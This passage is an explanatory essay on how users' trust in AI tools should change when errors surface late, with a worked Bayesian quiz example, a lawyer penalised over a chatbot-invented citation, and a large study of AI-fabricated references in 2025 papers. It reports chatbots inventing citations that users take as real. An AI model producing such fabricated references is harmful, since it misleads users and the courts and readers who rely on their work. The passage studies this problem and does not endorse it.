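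An error discovered late should affect trust differently from one noticed immediately. Suppose the quiz writer expects 80% accuracy with a prior strength of 10. She accepts 50 answers without checking them and counts each as a success, so her estimate rises to 58 ÷ 60, or 97%. A player then proves that one of the earliest answers was wrong. If she corrects only that answer, her estimate falls to 57 ÷ 60, or 95%. The same error would have lowered her estimate by 7 percentage points had she noticed it before seeing any other answers.

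But she has also learned that she can miss a wrong answer, which gives her a reason to doubt that the other 49 were right. If she stops counting the unchecked answers as evidence, she is left with her original expectation and one known failure, and her estimate is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. A late error therefore lowers her trust by 2 points if she blames only the chatbot, and by 24 if she also blames her own checking.

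A lawyer may not learn that a chatbot invented a citation until a judge tells her. By then she may have a new version of the chatbot, and may not remember which of several tools gave her the citation. Both make it harder to apply the lesson to the right system. The news also comes with a fine or public embarrassment. If she then gives up the tool, she may be reacting to the punishment rather than to a new belief about the tool's accuracy.

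Many researchers probably never learn of such errors in their papers, because no opponent has a reason to look up every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of those that appeared in 2025. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Researchers who haven't heard about a false reference may use the AI for references again in their next paper.
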